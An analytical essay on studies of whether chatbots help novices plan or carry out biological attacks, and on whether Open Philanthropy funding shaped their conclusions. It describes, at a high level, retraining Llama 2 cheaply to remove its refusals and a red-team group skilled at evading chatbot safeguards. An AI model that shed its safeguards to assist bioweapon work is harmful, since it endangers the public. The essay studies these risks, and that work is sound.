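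The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2, then the largest model with public weights. One was the chatbot as Meta had released it. Outside developers had retrained the other, which the team called "Spicy", to stop refusing requests, at a cost of about $200. The team had then spent about $20 more training it on virology papers. Participants could also search the web for papers and other material that the chatbots could not supply.

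Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while the Spicy version almost always tried to answer them. All but one of the participants found the Spicy version much more helpful. The researchers then compared the participants' chat logs with a private checklist of the information a person would need. None had obtained enough, though one came very close. The model wasted a lot of participants' time by making up references and facts. The researchers' tests suggested that it could guide someone through the easiest route in 30 minutes if the user could recognise and ignore its mistakes, but doing that takes a good deal of biological knowledge.

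This experiment compared a model with safeguards to one without them. That was a good way to test whether cheap retraining removes a model's refusals, and it clearly does. But the team did not compare the Spicy version with a search engine, which they needed to do to find out whether the model makes an attack easier.

Critics' second objection to the design was that any dangerous answers might have come from the virology papers the team had trained the model on. On 1 November the team posted a revised version of the paper, saying that the extra training had not appreciably improved the model. 1a3orn complained that they gave no evidence for this. The complaint is fair, because the paper reports no comparison of the model with and without the virology training. 1a3orn also pointed out that the revision supported the case for open release. If training on virology papers makes so little difference,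 a developer could leave virology out of a model and release it without much fear that someone would put the knowledge back. However, the team spent only $20 on the training, so its result is weak evidence for this conclusion too.

Gopal and colleagues wrote that current models had "arguably" not reached the point where uncontrolled release does more harm than good, and added, "Future models will." They wanted developers who release a model's weights, or let someone steal them, to be legally liable for any resulting catastrophe above a set number of deaths or amount of damage. Developers would have to insure against this liability, but a model with no feasible path to catastrophe would not raise their premiums.

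1a3orn called this kind of proposal criminalising open-source AI, and some commenters objected that liability and insurance are not a ban. But the proposal did include "severe criminal penalties" for developers without insurance. Another reply under the essay argued that a similar rule in 1995 would have prevented almost all open-source software. That comparison is weak, because most software of the time had no plausible route to a catastrophe and would have been cheap to insure. For open models, however, insurers might refuse to cover a pandemic at any price, and the rule would then work as a ban.

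### "Stuff that you can literally Google"

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, made a similar objection in the late 2023 Politico article on effective altruists in Washington, republished as *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. She was angry about a study by researchers funded by Open Philanthropy that suggested chatbots could greatly speed up the development of biological weapons. The article does not identify the study. Raji called the information "stuff that you can literally Google" and saw nothing exceptional in getting it from a chatbot. Two biosecurity researchers told Politico anonymously that they had seen little or no evidence that current or future models would significantly raise the risk.

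Berger replied for Open Philanthropy that data on potential catastrophes are bound to be limited because the catastrophes have not happened, and that this does not make the concerns unfounded. He is right about catastrophes themselves, but researchers can already measure how much a chatbot helps a student plan a laboratory procedure.

Gopal and colleagues agreed with Raji that the information was public, and had drawn up their own checklist from online resources and scientific publications. They argued that a chatbot is more convenient because it explains difficult material to non-experts and saves them from searching through many pages, and that people are more likely to attempt something that looks easy. 1a3orn responded by rewriting their paragraph for an imaginary world in which Google had only just appeared and people had previously relied on printed journals. The rewritten argument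 is just as plausible, yet hardly anyone would conclude from it that search engines should be illegal. Justifying restrictions on open models requires showing how much more convenient a chatbot is than Google and how much that difference matters to a would-be attacker.

Raji's objection has a similar gap. An expert who already knows the answer can quickly find each piece of it online, but a beginner may find much less in an hour, and a control group would have shown how much less. After a handful of searches, 1a3orn thought most of the alarming material was very easy to find, although 1a3orn had already read the answers in the paper. In 2023 the critics could fairly say that nobody had published proof of the danger, but they had not shown that chatbots made no difference. Researchers later studied that question in controlled trials.

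### Current models and future ones

One of Gopal's co-authors replied under the essay, speaking only for themselves. They agreed that a group using Google would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had discussed this beforehand but decided against it "for various reasons". They also agreed that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increase the risk from non-experts. They were considering adding a control group afterwards.

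The co-author stood by the warning about future models. In their view, a good chatbot is useful because it acts as a cheap expert. When they started working in a synthetic biology laboratory, most of their questions were the kind a beginner asks a senior graduate student, such as how to check whether an experiment has worked. A chatbot could probably answer those now. They asked whether people who were confident that chatbots would not help terrorists would also bet that chatbots would have almost no effect on ordinary biology research in the next three to ten years.

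This is a good challenge, particularly to anyone who hopes that open models will speed up cures for cancer. 1a3orn replied that chatbots might speed up laboratory work in a generic way, as Excel does, and that specialised biology models were much more likely to matter. 1a3orn also doubted that a tutor willing to explain weapons would help a terrorist much more than one who explained only ordinary biotechnology. If that is right, restricting open models achieves little, because a terrorist can ask a closed model innocent-sounding questions. But the argument does not rebut the co-author's main point that better models will probably help with harmful biology as well as useful biology.

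The co-author also explained why the team had run an experiment. They could have just written that experts had got the model to guide them and that it could probably do some of this for novices, but they thought that would be less clear to a broader audience, such as policymakers. The experiment was therefore partly a demonstration, meant to help policymakers understand something the team already believed. It could serve that purpose without a control group, but readers should not treat it as a measurement.

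Other commenters defended the policy paper by pointing to a footnote in which Seger and colleagues say that they do not claim existing models are too risky and make no predictions about the next generation. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models, but quoted another passage, in which Seger and colleagues call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. Seger and colleagues also wanted governments and developers to start preparing immediately. These passages are compatible, since people can prepare for a danger without predicting it, but a legislator would be unlikely to guess from the recommendations that the paper made no forecast. One of the paper's co-authors told 1a3orn that it was valid to criticize the biological literature they had cited and how strongly they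 had made their case.

A SecureBio employee, who disclosed that Open Philanthropy funded their work, agreed that none of the papers showed an increased risk from current models, and thought that even some of the authors were confused about whether they were trying to show one. But the employee said that critics had to allow for evidence that researchers keep to themselves, because publishing a realistic way for a non-expert to make a dangerous virus could lead someone to try it. The employee admitted that this secrecy makes mistakes hard to catch, because others can't check whether a researcher has misunderstood an unpublished example.

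1a3orn accepted that some facts are too dangerous to publish, but argued that an organisation seeking new laws based on secret evidence should be above reproach in its reasoning and funding. In 1a3orn's view, it should say what evidence would prove it wrong, invite trusted opponents to work with it, and pay them for their time. The SecureBio employee replied that democracies already pass laws about spying and nuclear secrets based on intelligence the public cannot see. That is true, but intelligence agencies answer to elected governments, unlike a private nonprofit.

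Secrecy is also a poor excuse for leaving out a control group. Gopal and colleagues blacked out the dangerous items on their checklist and published how many participants found each item. Publishing the same counts for a control group with only a search engine would have revealed nothing more about how to make a virus.

### How far the claims outran the results

Gopal and colleagues wrote that their results "demonstrate" that people can easily remove a model's safeguards once its weights are public, and that sufficiently capable future models without proper safeguards will help malicious people cause pandemics. The experiment supports the first claim. It could not demonstrate the second, because it tested only Llama 2, and no participant completed the task even with the uncensored version. Gopal and colleagues extrapolated the second claim from the general improvement of AI models.

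The extrapolation was reasonable. Models had been improving quickly, and developers cannot recall released weights. Training Llama 2 had cost an estimated $3 million to $6 million, while removing its refusals cost $200, so far more people could afford to remove a model's safeguards than to build one. But all of this was known before the study, and the results from its 17 participants added little.

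1a3orn accused Open Philanthropy of paying for research that would reach the same result whatever the facts were. The accusation is unfair to the comparison between the two versions of Llama, since the retrained version might have kept refusing. It fits the authors' main conclusion better. If the participants had found everything they needed, the authors could have said that open models were already dangerous. No participant did, and the authors said that future models would be dangerous. It is hard to think of a result that would have persuaded them that releasing more capable models was safe.

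Other organisations then exaggerated the classroom exercise. Soice and colleagues said the students had not had time to ask a chatbot to walk them through a laboratory protocol. Yet 1a3orn quotes the Center for AI Safety citing their paper for the claim that systems like ChatGPT can synthesise expert knowledge about the deadliest pathogens, "providing step-by-step instructions about how a person could create them". Seger and colleagues were more careful, writing that models "may" reduce the expertise required, and Sandbrink hedged nearly every claim. The charge of overclaiming is strong against the Center for AI Safety's sentence and the classroom paper's abstract, fairly strong against Gopal and colleagues, and weak against Sandbrink.

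1a3orn exaggerated too, in writing that the policy paper "vastly misrepresents the state of the evidence". One commenter who agreed that the experiments were poor thought this was inaccurate, because Seger and colleagues made no strong claims about current models. 1a3orn also justified choosing the paper by saying that many people in AI policy had praised it. The four people in question were its co-authors, one of whom said they had only called it timely.

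### Whether the money explains it

The papers have quite different links to Open Philanthropy.

| Paper | Link to Open Philanthropy | View of the chatbots of 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues | Names no funder; two authors list SecureBio, a grantee, as an employer | Cannot yet guide a novice reliably to a pandemic |
| Sandbrink | Open Philanthropy paid for his doctoral research | May or may not teach better than a search engine |
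| Gopal and colleagues | Open Philanthropy funded the work | Arguably not yet too dangerous to release |
| Seger and colleagues | At least $5 million in grants to the Centre for the Governance of AI, by 1a3orn's count | No claim that they are too risky to release |

1a3orn described both the classroom paper and Sandbrink's article as funded by Open Philanthropy. The classroom paper's only known link to Open Philanthropy is indirect, through SecureBio. The exercise took one hour in an existing course, so it would hardly have needed a grant.

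1a3orn suggested two explanations for the pattern. Open Philanthropy might have been curious about the risk and funded experiments that, through an oversight, could not measure it, and policy groups then misused the results. Or it might have already favoured a ban and wanted something that looked scientific enough to cite in a footnote supporting one. 1a3orn thought the truth could be somewhere in between, and later accepted as reasonable a commenter's version in which Open Philanthropy acted less deliberately.

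An employee of another organisation funded by Open Philanthropy doubted that the foundation had asked anyone to study open models and biology. They could remember it requesting only one specific project from their employer in a year and a half, and guessed that the subject appealed to people who worry about AI safety. This account concerns a different organisation and comes from someone whose employer depended on the funder, but it fits what is known about general-support grants. Researchers could still choose a topic because they hope it will please the funder, although the employee said they had not seen that happen.

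Sandbrink is the best evidence against the view that funding simply led researchers to exaggerate the danger. Open Philanthropy funded his doctorate, yet he made the most cautious claims of the funded researchers. In the December 2023 version of his article, he pointed out that the classroom exercise had no comparison group looking for the same information on the internet, and he called for more carefully controlled studies. Open Philanthropy had also funded the Future of Humanity Institute, as the employee noted, and a researcher at the institute wrote the paper that 1a3orn used to argue that knowledge is not the main obstacle.

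Kevin Esvelt, the senior author on both MIT papers, had strong views before either exercise. In 2022 he published a paper about preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. The funding for the Llama exercise therefore cannot be the source of his concern, though the 2022 paper does not show what he thought before his first grant from Open Philanthropy. He and his co-authors also described themselves as makers of open-source software who regretted their findings, so they had some reason to hope for a different result.

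The evidence suggests selection more than influence. Open Philanthropy funded people who already thought the danger was serious, and people who are sure of an answer can easily underrate the need for a control group. If there was any influence, the best evidence of it would be a record of why Gopal's team discussed a Google control and then dropped it. Lack of time would be an innocent reason, but worry about how a funder or policymaker would interpret a null result would be much more damaging.

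## What studies found, set beside who paid for them

At least two Open Philanthropy grantees published work that found little danger, so its funding did not always lead to the same conclusion. One was RAND, which ran the comparison with ordinary internet access that Gopal's team had discussed and dropped.

### RAND's fifteen teams

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes a red-team exercise, in which researchers play the part of attackers. The exercise used two chatbots from the summer of 2023, which RAND calls LLM A and LLM B but does not identify. The 45 participants, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, worked in 15 teams of three.

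Twelve teams took part in the main experiment. RAND wrote four scenarios, with attackers such as a doomsday cult and a private military company, and gave each to three teams. Of those three, chosen at random, one had only the internet, one also had LLM A and one also had LLM B. Each team had seven weeks, and at most 80 hours per person, to write a plan for a biological attack.

Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They discussed their scores at a two-day meeting and then scored the plans again. RAND multiplied the biology and operations scores and took the square root, so a plan had to do well on both to get a high overall score. One team with LLM A got 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it 2.37 overall.

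| Access | Average score | Difference from internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 3.52 | | |
| Internet and LLM A | 3.64 | +0.12 | 0.87 |
| Internet and LLM B | 2.96 | −0.56 | 0.25 |
| Internet and either chatbot | 3.30 | −0.22 | 0.64 |

The teams with chatbots did slightly worse on average, by an amount that chance could easily produce. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the chatbots had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. No plan scored high enough for RAND to call it satisfactory.

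LLM A refused many questions, so its users went back to Google, while LLM B's users got freer answers but spent time checking them. One team complained that LLM A would not discuss things that were "all public online". A note in the report compares this complaint with a similar remark by Deborah Raji, one of Open Philanthropy's critics. The think tank, which had Open Philanthropy funding, cited her in support of its own finding.

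RAND ran three extra teams with chatbots. Two knew little about biology or chatbots, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was expert at getting around chatbots' safeguards and had the best score, 5.24. But it started late, and its plan was left out of the experts' meeting, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The team's strong biology seems to have come mainly from reading published papers.

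RAND concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a chatbot. This is also the experiment's main weakness, because with four teams in one group and eight in the other, a single talented team can change the result. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better, so a small but useful improvement is possible. RAND wrote in its summary that planning such an attack "currently lies beyond their capability frontier", which is more confident than the data justify and errs toward reassurance.

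A week after RAND released its result, *AI Biorisk*, an essay in the Hyperdimensional newsletter, cited it to support doubts that chatbots would add much to what is already online.

The report says that "gifts from RAND supporters and income from operations" paid for the research. Open Philanthropy had made large discretionary gifts to RAND in 2023, so it may well have paid for some of this work, but readers can't tell from the statement. On the same page, RAND promises to disclose who funds its published research, but a statement that names no donor barely does that.

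### Eight weeks in a laboratory

RAND's teams only had to write plans. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help beginners with the practical work. Most of the researchers worked at Active Site, a nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

The trial ran from June to August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related subject. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet alone, and the researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries on their devices. Everyone had four hours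 of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

Participants had five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. All the materials were harmless. Participants knew the goal of each task but had no instructions, and had to pick what they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant supplies. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. Before the trial began, the researchers publicly registered their main outcome, the number of people who completed the three middle tasks.

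Four of the 77 people with chatbots did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The researchers tested only whether chatbots helped (a one-sided test), and the p-value was 0.759. This means that if chatbots made no difference, the chatbot group would do at least this well about three times in four.

Success rates were lower than expected in both groups. The researchers had planned for 18.8% without chatbots and 40.4% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. It would have had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

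But the trial does limit how many percentage points chatbots could have added to the success rate. A standard calculation from the counts gives a 95% confidence interval from a decrease of about 10 points to an increase of about 7. The researchers had expected an increase of more than 21 points, which now looks very unlikely under the conditions of this trial.

Other results were better for the chatbots:

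- In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025).
- The chatbot group finished growing cells about six days sooner on average.
- The researchers tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the chatbot group completed 21 of them.
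- A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The researchers built the pooled model after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The range of its estimate also includes no benefit. Still, the results together suggest that chatbots gave beginners some help, particularly with getting started.

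The chatbots gave usable instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences wrong. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, people with chatbots became less convinced that chatbots were helping them, while people without them became more convinced that chatbots would have helped.

The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body set up by AI companies), the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The first two each had a representative on the advisory board, which advised on the design and considered whether publication would be dangerous. According to Hong and colleagues, the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The board could in principle have withheld the paper, but it authorised publication of a result that fell short of nearly everyone's predictions.

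Many of the people involved were already worried about AI and biology. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, for example, sat on a committee that decided which participants had attended enough sessions to count in one of the analyses. The committee didn't know which group each participant was in. This kind of blinding, along with the registered outcome, made people's expectations much less able to affect the result than in the 2023 exercises.

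### How much help would be dangerous

Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, had already tried to work out how much uplift would matter. His report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), estimates the risk from a lone attacker or very small group trying to start an epidemic. He multiplies the number of people with various levels of training by the shares who could make a virus, who would try, and who would avoid being stopped, among other factors.

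Righetti supposes that AI lets an extra 10% of people with a STEM bachelor's degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them write good attack plans. He estimates that, with no new safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%, adding about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Six specialists and five forecasters who reviewed the work gave a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. All these figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the higher risk is 0.15% to 13%.

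This alarming report comes from an institute that Open Philanthropy has funded, but Righetti specifies what evidence would show that AI had reached the dangerous level. For laboratory skills, it would be a randomised trial showing the 10-point rise. For attack plans, it would be a "satisfactory" rating from a panel like RAND's. None of RAND's plans got that rating, and the upper end of the laboratory trial's confidence interval is about 7 points, even though its tasks were simpler than making influenza. By Righetti's standard, these studies did not show that the chatbots of 2023 or mid-2025 were that dangerous, and they cannot show whether newer ones are.

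### A grantee who thought AI hardly mattered

Michael Montague wrote *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) while working at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In it he disagrees with much of what Open Philanthropy's other grantees were saying, and at the end he acknowledges grants from Open Philanthropy.

He argues that to cause a global catastrophe, an engineered organism must be able to spread and be new to the people defending against it. How well an organism spreads depends much more on its hosts and surroundings than on its own genes. The virus that causes COVID-19 has 25 genes, by his count, while humans have about 27,000, and people's behaviour also affects the spread. Nobody can therefore calculate from a design whether a new organism will spread. Its makers would have to test it under realistic conditions, then change and retest it many times,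 which only a large and well-funded group could afford. He thinks better AI would not help, because the necessary data about the outside world do not exist.

Montague concludes that lone attackers and careless scientists could not make such an organism. He thinks restricting access to biotechnology, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA, does little good because any group able to test how an organism spreads could easily get around the restrictions. He would rather have intelligence agencies look for the testing. Open Philanthropy funded Montague and also paid for the doctorate of Sandbrink, who gave governments the opposite advice in the same year. Sandbrink recommended screening all synthetic DNA orders and considering limits on the open release of powerful language models.

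Montague's paper is weak as a reply to the experiments at MIT. It contains no original data, and Montague claims without any measurement that testing spread is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. Montague also largely sets aside known viruses, arguing that doctors would know how to respond to them, but Gopal and colleagues had tested whether people could find out how to get one, the 1918 influenza virus.

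Montague's paper shows that someone could take Open Philanthropy's money, reject the idea that AI made lone attackers a serious threat, and thank the funder in print. Montague also thanks Kevin Esvelt, senior author on both MIT papers, for "stimulating and cordial disagreements". CSET, another grantee, took a milder position in a 2023 explainer by Steph Batalis, who wrote that even non-experts could already cause biological harm without AI and recommended safeguards at many stages.

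### Sceptics who work for AI companies

The best-known sceptical review also has conflicts of interest. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues concluded that existing research was immature and often speculative, and that current AI did not pose an immediate biological risk. Four of the paper's 13 authors, including the first and the last, worked at Cohere or Mistral AI, which both sell general-purpose language models and have released open-weight ones. The other authors worked at universities or at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The paper lists these employers but names no funder.

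In their review, Peppin and colleagues advise researchers and governments to study every stage of an attack, from getting materials to releasing a pathogen. They also advise concentrating on AI models built or trained for biology "rather than all general purpose AI models". This advice would suit Cohere and Mistral, though it may still be right. Peppin and colleagues correctly criticised the MIT classroom exercise for having no comparison with the internet, and they asked for research linking information to later stages of an attack. The laboratory trial provided some of that research.

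The review also overstates its case in places. It says that all the studies that compared chatbots with the internet found "a non-significant increase in risk", but RAND's estimate was a decrease, and the review lists the significance of an Anthropic result as unclear. The heading of a second table says that AI tools do not overcome the practical barriers to making a pathogen, but the list of barriers comes from a 2018 National Academies report, published before most of those tools existed.

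The December 2024 preprint of Peppin and colleagues' review quoted OpenAI's judgement that its o1 models posed "limited risk". The version published in June 2025 instead cited OpenAI's finding that a newer system, deep research, had reached the company's medium-risk threshold, and quoted Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to match or beat people on several biology tests. The abstract still said there was no immediate risk.

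### Ten studies side by side

In 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 undergraduates. According to Peppin and colleagues, the study found no statistically significant uplift over the internet. Gryphon Scientific, which had worked with RAND, also helped with this study. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017.

The other is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test of 2025, which asks the kind of troubleshooting questions that come up in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of expert virologists, as Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported in February 2026. Open Philanthropy gave SecureBio a $37,000 grant in March 2025, the month before SecureBio published the test. According to the grant page, the money was for comparing AI with experts working as a group. Groups usually beat their average member,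 so this comparison would probably make the AI look less impressive.

In the table, "grantee" means that Open Philanthropy has funded the organisation, though not necessarily the study.

| Study | Main employers | Funding | Control group with internet only | Main finding | Policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | MIT, SecureBio | None named; SecureBio is a grantee | No | Chatbots will make pandemic agents widely accessible | Test models, remove risky papers from training data, screen DNA orders |
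| Sandbrink, 2023 | Oxford | Open Philanthropy | No experiment | Chatbots lower the barriers to misuse | Control access, consider limits on open release |
| Gopal and colleagues, 2023 | MIT, SecureBio | Open Philanthropy | No | Future open models will help attackers | Make developers liable and insured |
| Montague, 2023 | Johns Hopkins, Oxford | Open Philanthropy | No experiment | AI does not ease the hardest step | Use intelligence agencies, rely less on access controls |
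| Mouton and colleagues, 2024 | RAND, a grantee | Gifts to RAND and its own income | Yes | No significant difference | Keep monitoring new models |
| OpenAI, 2024 | OpenAI, a grantee | The company | Yes | No significant uplift | Do more work on risk thresholds |
| Virology Capabilities Test, 2025 | SecureBio | SecureBio is a grantee | No | AI beats most expert virologists | Reconsider how biology handles dual-use technology |
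| Peppin and colleagues, 2025 | Cohere, Mistral AI, universities | None named | No experiment | No immediate risk | Focus on biological models and on better studies |
| Righetti, 2025 | Centre for the Governance of AI | The centre is a grantee | No experiment | Enough uplift would greatly raise the risk | Add safeguards if AI reaches the threshold |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Active Site | Frontier Model Forum, Sentinel Bio, Packard Foundation | Yes | No significant difference in the main result | Keep testing in real laboratories |

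Eight of the ten studies have a link to Open Philanthropy, through the study itself, an author, or an employer other than a university. Five of those eight mainly warn that chatbots seriously add to the danger, or could soon do so. The other three, by Montague, RAND and OpenAI, do not, and neither do the two studies with no known link.

| | Alarming | Not alarming |
|---|---|---|
| Link to Open Philanthropy | 5 | 3 |
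| No known link | 0 | 2 |

All five alarming studies have a link, which seems to support the critics, but a pattern this uneven would turn up by chance nearly half the time if funding had nothing to do with the conclusions. This estimate comes from Fisher's exact test, which the laboratory trial also used. There are 252 ways to choose five studies from ten, and the test treats each as equally likely. In 56 of them, all five come from the eight studies with a link, a probability of about 22%. In another 56, both unlinked studies are alarming, which is the opposite extreme. Counting both extremes gives a p-value of 112/252, or 0.44.

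This figure depends heavily on which studies the table includes and which it counts as linked. Righetti gives the laboratory trial an indirect link to Open Philanthropy, and counting it as linked raises the p-value to 1, the highest possible. Leaving the trial unlinked and ignoring OpenAI's grant because of its age lowers it to 0.17. Also adding two reassuring studies without a link would lower it to 0.03, below the usual cut-off. One plausible candidate is a January 2024 statement by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which the US Congress set up, that chatbots did not significantly increase the risk of someone making a bioweapon. Another is a 2025 National Academies report, commissioned by the US government, which found that AI tools could not yet design a new virus.

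The studies are also less independent than the test assumes, so the evidence is even weaker than the calculation suggests. The two MIT papers share a senior author, Gryphon Scientific worked on both the RAND and OpenAI studies, and Righetti was involved in two of the ten.

A study's method explains its findings better than its funder does. Three of the ten studies had a control group with internet access only, and none of them reported alarming results. Five of the other seven did. Fisher's test gives these counts a p-value of 0.17, which is weak evidence but stronger than the 0.44 for funding. None of the controlled experiments by RAND, OpenAI and Active Site found a significant effect on its main measure, whether or not the organization had a link to Open Philanthropy.

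This does not entirely clear Open Philanthropy, which may have been more willing to pay for work without control groups, or may have chosen researchers who felt less need for them. But the critics claim that funding influences findings, and the controlled studies by two grantees, RAND and OpenAI, both produced results that went against the funder's fears.

### What the table leaves out

The studies address different questions, so simply counting their conclusions is misleading. The Virology Capabilities Test gave an alarming result and the laboratory trial a mostly reassuring one, but they can both be right, because a beginner may not know what to ask a knowledgeable model or notice when its answer is wrong. Testing a model's knowledge is also much quicker than running an eight-week laboratory trial. A funder that paid for many knowledge tests and few trials would get many worrying results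 even if every researcher were honest.

The choice of participants also matters. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people than beginners, and thought a disgruntled virologist with AI was more likely to succeed than an untrained person. A trial with novices provides little evidence about that danger, so its null result should not reassure people who were worried about virologists.

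Researchers and journalists can also describe the same result differently. The abstract of the laboratory trial says that chatbots "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures but "were associated with a modest performance benefit". Transformer reported that they "didn't significantly help". Both descriptions are fair, but someone filling in a table has to pick one, and people who distrust the funders might pick differently from people who share the funders' worries.

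Unpublished studies could change the count in either direction. A researcher might not publish a null result because it is dull or because a funder would dislike it. They might also withhold an alarming result because it could help an attacker. Companies sometimes publish a conclusion with too little detail for others to judge it. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 in 2024, but Peppin and colleagues could not find the sample size or tell whether the result was statistically significant.

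The date of a study may matter more than anything else in the table. Chatbots that were little use to an attacker in 2023 could have much more capable successors in 2026, so two studies can disagree without either funder having had any effect. The chatbots RAND tested are now more than three years old, and nearly all the models in the laboratory trial came out before July 2025. Hong and colleagues say that their result is not an estimate of the worst that the most advanced AI could do. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm. RAND has also published more worrying results since 2024. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise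 an attacker needs.

### Why drug trials are an imperfect guide

Medicine has enough studies to measure the effect of sponsorship. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, published by the medical research network Cochrane, compared industry-sponsored drug and device studies with studies that had no industry sponsor. The industry-sponsored studies reported favourable results 1.27 times as often and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often. Their conclusions also matched their results less often.

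These findings are a good reason to take funding seriously, even when no one can point to a mistake in a particular paper. But a drug company usually owns the product being tested, often designs the trial and holds the data, and clearly wants a particular result. Open Philanthropy has no such product and often gives money without choosing the project. It does want to see that its priorities are right, and perhaps to persuade others that they are, which could still affect whom it funds.

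OpenAI is closer to a drug company because it was testing its own product, but it is hard to say which result would have suited it. Finding no uplift makes GPT-4 easier to sell, while finding a danger could support rules that burden smaller rivals. The interests of Cohere and Mistral are easier to identify, since strict rules on general-purpose or open-weight models could cost them business. Authors employed by those two companies therefore resemble a drug company's staff more than Montague did at Johns Hopkins.

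## RAND's grants and its part in the 2023 US executive order on AI

RAND staff were pressing for strict AI rules before they knew the result of RAND's comparison of teams with and without chatbots, which turned out to be reassuring. While the exercise was running, a RAND scientist told the Senate that existing AI could assist a biological attack. RAND researchers also helped the White House with an executive order on AI in autumn 2023. Open Philanthropy had given RAND millions of dollars that year, and critics concluded that the foundation had bought a say in federal policy.

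### Three totals for the same year

RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decides how to spend Open Philanthropy's gifts. He has mostly used them to train people in technology policy and to pay for research on emerging technology.

| Date | Amount | Use |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | Training programme and research fund |
| May 2023 | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | Training, research fund, RAND's graduate school, a centre for China studies |
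| April 2024 | $2.5 million | Training and research fund |
| July 2024 (apparently) | $5 million | Emerging technology initiatives |
| After July 2024 | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The same four uses as in October 2023 |

Politico's figure for 2023, "more than $15 million", is the sum of the April and May gifts. Its article came out too early to include the October gift. Senator Ted Cruz later put the year's total at $16 million, citing the grant pages for April and October. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation* (2023) and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) describe those two gifts, which do add up to $16 million, but Cruz left out the May gift of $10 million for biosecurity. The three gifts total $26 million for 2023, and all the gifts in the table total $42 million. Politico is the only source for the $10 million, but RAND's spokesman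 answered questions about the $15 million apparently without disputing the figure.

Politico's total is better for judging the executive order. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, so the gift made that month could have paid for little or none of RAND's work on it. However, RAND may have known that more money was coming, and hoping for a gift can influence people as much as receiving one.

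### A licensing plan for congressional staff

Matheny (2023) advised a Senate committee on AI in March 2023, a month before the first gift in the table. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he suggested considering a regulatory framework for AI, but did not mention licences. He also suggested tracking where powerful computing hardware goes and what people use it for. He wanted more money for biodefence because AI might help someone design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones.

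On 19 April, Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND who had worked alongside Matheny in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a set of policy groups founded by the eBay billionaire Pierre Omidyar. Under the proposal, Congress would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems by requiring licences. According to *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Alstott wrote that he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet.

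RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, confirmed the email and said Alstott had wanted the document kept private because it was not yet final. There is nothing sinister in circulating a draft privately for comments, but 40 congressional staff are a large part of the audience that a finished proposal would have had. Developers of open-weight models, who had the most to lose from licensing, could not easily respond to a plan they had not seen.

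Hiday also told Politico that RAND's "strict guidelines" prevent any funder from influencing its analysis or outcomes, and that the year's gifts had no bearing on its recommendations. RAND reviews the quality of its research publications and discloses who paid for them. But it does not count testimony as a research publication, and a private proposal that is "not a RAND report" presumably gets no such review either. RAND's safeguards were therefore weakest for the work that reached lawmakers most directly.

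### What senators heard about biological weapons

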